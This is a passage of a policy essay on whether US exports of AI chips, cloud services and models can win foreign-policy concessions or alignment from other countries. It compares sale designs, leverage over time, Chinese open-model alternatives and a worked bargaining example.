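IFP argues that cloud services make it harder for China to gain a foothold, because a Chinese company would have to compete on hardware, platform and applications at once. But Bresnick points out that American cloud companies already offer Chinese models. An American-run data centre may therefore keep Chinese chips out of a country, but not Chinese models.

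### Where a refused buyer would go

In July 2025, Lu and Winter-Levy wrote that only the United States could export advanced AI chips in large quantities. Nine months later, Fedasiuk and Torres (2026), in *The Lithography Loophole*, judged that China would almost certainly be able to make millions of high-end dies, the pieces of silicon inside finished chips, in 2026. Chinese companies may buy most of this output, so it doesn't yet give swing states a second supplier. But the forecast supports the advocates' belief that the American advantage is temporary.

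For now, a country that can't get American chips will mostly have to wait or do less, but one that can't get an American model can use a Chinese one immediately, and may prefer it anyway. Lu and Winter-Levy report that Chinese cloud companies in Southeast Asia typically charge 20 to 40 per cent less than American ones. Alibaba's Qwen3 models reportedly support 119 languages, compared with 12 for Meta's Llama 4. Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch* (2026) quotes Saif Khan, a former Commerce Department adviser, who expects much of the world to prefer Chinese open-weight models "at least on the margin".

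Refused buyers could also work together. While the diffusion rule was still policy, the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS, 2025) warned that countries in the rule's middle tier might form their own bloc. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* (2026) calls this possibility a "third stack", combining open models with hardware from several sources. The members would have to agree on standards and pool their purchases, and Washington could tempt them away one at a time with better offers.

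Bargaining for concessions delays sales, which is a drawback even when the buyer agrees. According to Winter-Levy, Microsoft repeatedly complained about the long wait for licences to supply G42, even after G42 had reportedly removed its Huawei equipment. Emirati sources said Chinese officials cited the delay as evidence that the United States was arrogant and unreliable. If the advocates are right that early sales matter most, a slow negotiation could lose more than it gains.

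### Keeping a rival out, or winning a friend

Most advocates of promotion want buyers to choose American technology over Chinese technology. The America First Policy Institute expects this to reduce China's influence, which is different from expecting buyers to support the United States. IFP would judge the exports programme by how soon data centres open, how fully customers use them, whether cloud customers renew and how much private investment the programme attracts. All of these measures could improve without a buyer changing its foreign policy.

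The critics are therefore partly worried about something that many advocates don't propose. IMD's scholars fear that Washington will use AI to compel foreign policy alignment, while the Foundation for American Innovation mainly wants customers and common standards. But the worry is reasonable, because a later administration could use those customers' dependence for its own purposes.

Keeping a rival out is easier than winning political alignment, because a supplier can specify which equipment must go and check that it has been removed. Demanding this can also make alignment harder to win, since a government that has just paid to remove Huawei equipment will expect something more in return for a vote on Taiwan.

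### Threats and promises

The IFP comments and the IMD article both point out that it is hard to press a buyer while asking for its trust. Stanford FSI's memo, based partly on a workshop with Carnegie five days after the June 2026 order, considers a possible solution called "assured access". The United States would guarantee a country access to frontier AI in exchange for safety and security commitments. The memo notes that many governments do not see Washington as a credible long-term partner. It considers the bargain most viable with countries that have something the United States wants, such as India's data or Brazil's energy. These countries could retaliate if Washington broke its promise, whereas a poorer country would have to rely on the promise alone.

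The memo also suggests that a country may be able to use its leverage only once before the other side finds alternatives. The America First Policy Institute recounts a 2025 episode that shows how quickly that search can begin. On 29 September, the United States extended export restrictions to the foreign subsidiaries of blacklisted Chinese companies. Ten days later, Beijing threatened to control products anywhere in the world that contained Chinese rare earths, a group of metals used in chips and magnets. Washington suspended its new rule for a year, though wider trade talks may also have influenced the decision. Two months after the threat, the United States launched Pax Silica to find other sources. China won a specific concession but also gave the United States a strong reason to depend on it less.

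Leicht wants exporters to avoid alarming buyers in this way. He advises against overusing contracts that forbid Chinese technology, particularly with allies. The supplier could instead let buyers run open models on American hardware, or use some of that hardware as they like after a few years. The Bureau of Industry and Security took a harder line in its November 2026 regulation, warning that countries that tolerate evasion could face a lower status across the export-control system.

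### Four ways to grant access

No AI agreement has lasted long enough to show what it does to a buyer's foreign policy. The judgements in the table are therefore inferences from research on aid, arms and earlier technologies, and some may not hold for AI.

| Design | What it could plausibly obtain | For how long | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| One large chip sale | A specific concession before delivery | Until most of the chips arrive, unless the concession is hard to reverse | The buyer diverts the chips or goes back on its word |
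| Access renewed in stages | Repeated compliance with terms the supplier can check | While the buyer wants the next delivery and has no good alternative | The supplier needs the buyer too much to refuse a renewal |
| Supplier-run cloud | Control over who uses the computing power | While moving elsewhere is expensive | Fear of a cut-off leads the buyer to build an alternative |
| Unconditional offer with guarantees | Sales, wide use and perhaps goodwill | While the products remain competitive | The supplier gets no concession, and its next government may break the guarantee |

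A supplier making one large chip sale has most of its leverage before delivery. Sislin found that promises and rewards made requests that the United States tied to arms transfers more likely to succeed, so a big shipment could plausibly secure a base agreement or the removal of a Chinese supplier. It is much less likely to secure years of votes. Wang found that the effect of an increase in aid on votes soon faded, and China broke with Moscow while still using Soviet factories. The supplier would do better to ask for something that is hard to undo, such as the sale of a company's Chinese investments.

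An exporter that grants access in stages can still withhold what it hasn't delivered, but under a fixed schedule this leverage shrinks with each delivery. Suppose a country is due 100,000 chips in five equal yearly deliveries. After the first delivery it still has 80,000 to lose, and after the fourth only 20,000. The exporter could keep the figure at 80,000 by authorising another 20,000 each year. Qatar's agreement runs through 2028, so Washington's leverage there will depend increasingly on what Qatar expects to receive afterwards.

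Staged access also requires a supplier willing to cut off supply. American presidents kept certifying that Pakistan had no nuclear device while they needed its help in Afghanistan, and Sullivan and her colleagues found that recipients of more military aid tended to cooperate less. Renewals should therefore work best when they depend on narrow, measurable terms, such as smuggling controls rather than general friendliness, and when the supplier can do without the recipient's help.

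Supplier-run cloud gives the supplier the most control over how a country uses AI, but there is little reason to expect the same control over its diplomacy. EU countries with Russian-designed reactors condemned the invasion of Ukraine while they still needed Russian fuel, and India kept its nuclear weapons programme when the United States stopped supplying fuel for its Tarapur reactors. A cloud supplier could enforce a ban on military use or on Chinese customers for as long as the contract lasted. If it also threatened to close accounts over a UN vote, customers in other countries would have reason to leave before they faced the same threat.

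An unconditional offer would make no political demands, though it could keep basic checks against smuggling. In Clayton and colleagues' model, a dominant country can preserve more of its power by limiting its ability to coerce others. The June order overrode Anthropic's commitments to its customers, so the guarantee would have to hold even if the supplier's government wanted to break it. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) proposes that middle powers keep stocks of advanced chips, make their software portable between clouds and hold open-weight models in reserve. A supplier that helped its customers do this would give them protection that did not depend on its promises.

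China's published models already come close to this design, because nobody can withdraw a copy a country has downloaded. They may win China users and goodwill but give it no simple way to enforce a request.

A supplier could also guarantee the services a country already uses and bargain only over new ones. Hospitals, for example, would not have to fear a sudden cut-off, and the supplier would still have something to offer. This might ease the conflict between threats and promises, but only if both sides could agree on which services were protected.

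### If AI matters more than aid ever did

These inferences may all underestimate the leverage AI could provide. American programme aid was on average tiny compared with recipients' economies, and Tarapur supplied little of India's electricity. A country that relied on foreign AI for much of its office work, medical care and defence against hackers would have far more to lose. Stanford FSI's memo accepts that the United States could gain unprecedented leverage if the leading models pull well ahead of the rest. Leicht (2026), written in *The Moonshot* just after the suspension of Fable 5, goes further, arguing that if AI becomes powerful enough, countries without a leading system of their own will be at the mercy of those that have one.

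The history of arms supplies is evidence against part of this objection. Pakistan needed weapons against an enemy it thought might destroy it, and still refused the American demands it cared about most. But no arms supplier could have halted much of a country's economy in one evening, as an AI supplier might.

The main reply is that a more important service also makes a second supplier more valuable. In the invented example used for the bargaining condition, access was worth 100, the best alternative was worth 70, and the chance of losing access was 0.6 after refusing a demand and 0.1 after complying. Now suppose AI matters ten times as much, so access is worth 1,000 and the alternative 700. In both cases, the buyer can improve its alternative enough to close two-thirds of the gap between the two, at a cost of 10.

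| | Original stakes | Stakes ten times higher |
|---|---|---|
| Most the buyer will concede at first | 15 | 150 |
| Expected gain from a better alternative if the buyer complies | 0.1 × 20 = 2 | 0.1 × 200 = 20 |
| Is the improvement worth its cost of 10? | No | Yes |
| Most the buyer will concede after deciding | 15 | 50 |

When the stakes are higher, the buyer invests in an alternative that it would have done without at lower stakes. This removes two-thirds of the leverage the supplier would otherwise have had, but the supplier can still obtain more than it could at the original stakes (50 instead of 15). The reply therefore weakens the objection but doesn't defeat it, and how much it weakens it depends on what a good alternative costs.

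At the frontier of AI, Leicht roughly estimates that cost at $500 billion over four years for a coalition that might start with the EU, Canada and Australia. The project would need about 3 million chips comparable to Nvidia's Blackwell, so it would probably still depend on American hardware. Brookings makes the same point about Noetra, a Japanese project to develop AI for robots and factories, which plans to use about 27,500 Nvidia chips.

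Most swing states could not afford anything similar. Their second supplier will usually be whoever publishes the best open model, currently China. If such models stay close to the frontier, swing states can depend more on AI without depending more on Washington. History will be a poorer guide if the models fall far behind.

### Reasons to sell that do not depend on alignment

Exports can be worthwhile even if no buyer changes how it votes. The America First Policy Institute notes that the United States accounted for 19.2 per cent of world demand for semiconductors in 2024, while American companies hold 50.4 per cent of the market. Foreign customers therefore pay for much of the industry's research. Government-backed exports can also carry security terms, such as a requirement to use technology that verifies where a chip is. Lu and Winter-Levy expect AI infrastructure to improve healthcare,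 education and farming in poorer countries, which would benefit people there however their governments voted.

These aims favour different customers. The Gulf states can pay for very large data centres, while many poorer countries need something smaller. IFP cites Microsoft and G42's one-gigawatt project in Kenya, which had reportedly stalled, as a warning against building more than customers will use. It recommends spending public money in places such as Brazil, Egypt and Indonesia, where American and Chinese companies are still competing, rather than in the Gulf or the EU, where American companies are already established.

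Public money is limited, too. IFP puts the authorised funding of the two main American export lenders at about $305 billion over six years, for projects of every kind, while the largest American cloud companies expected to invest $650 billion in AI in 2026. The America First Policy Institute wants the lenders to reserve up to a quarter of their limits, or about $75 billion, for the exports programme. GPPi warns that the government might claim credit for sales that companies would have made without help, so the selection problem affects the commercial case as well as the political one.

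A political demand can also put these other benefits at risk. If a buyer refuses and goes elsewhere, the United States loses the revenue and the chance to check who is using the chips.
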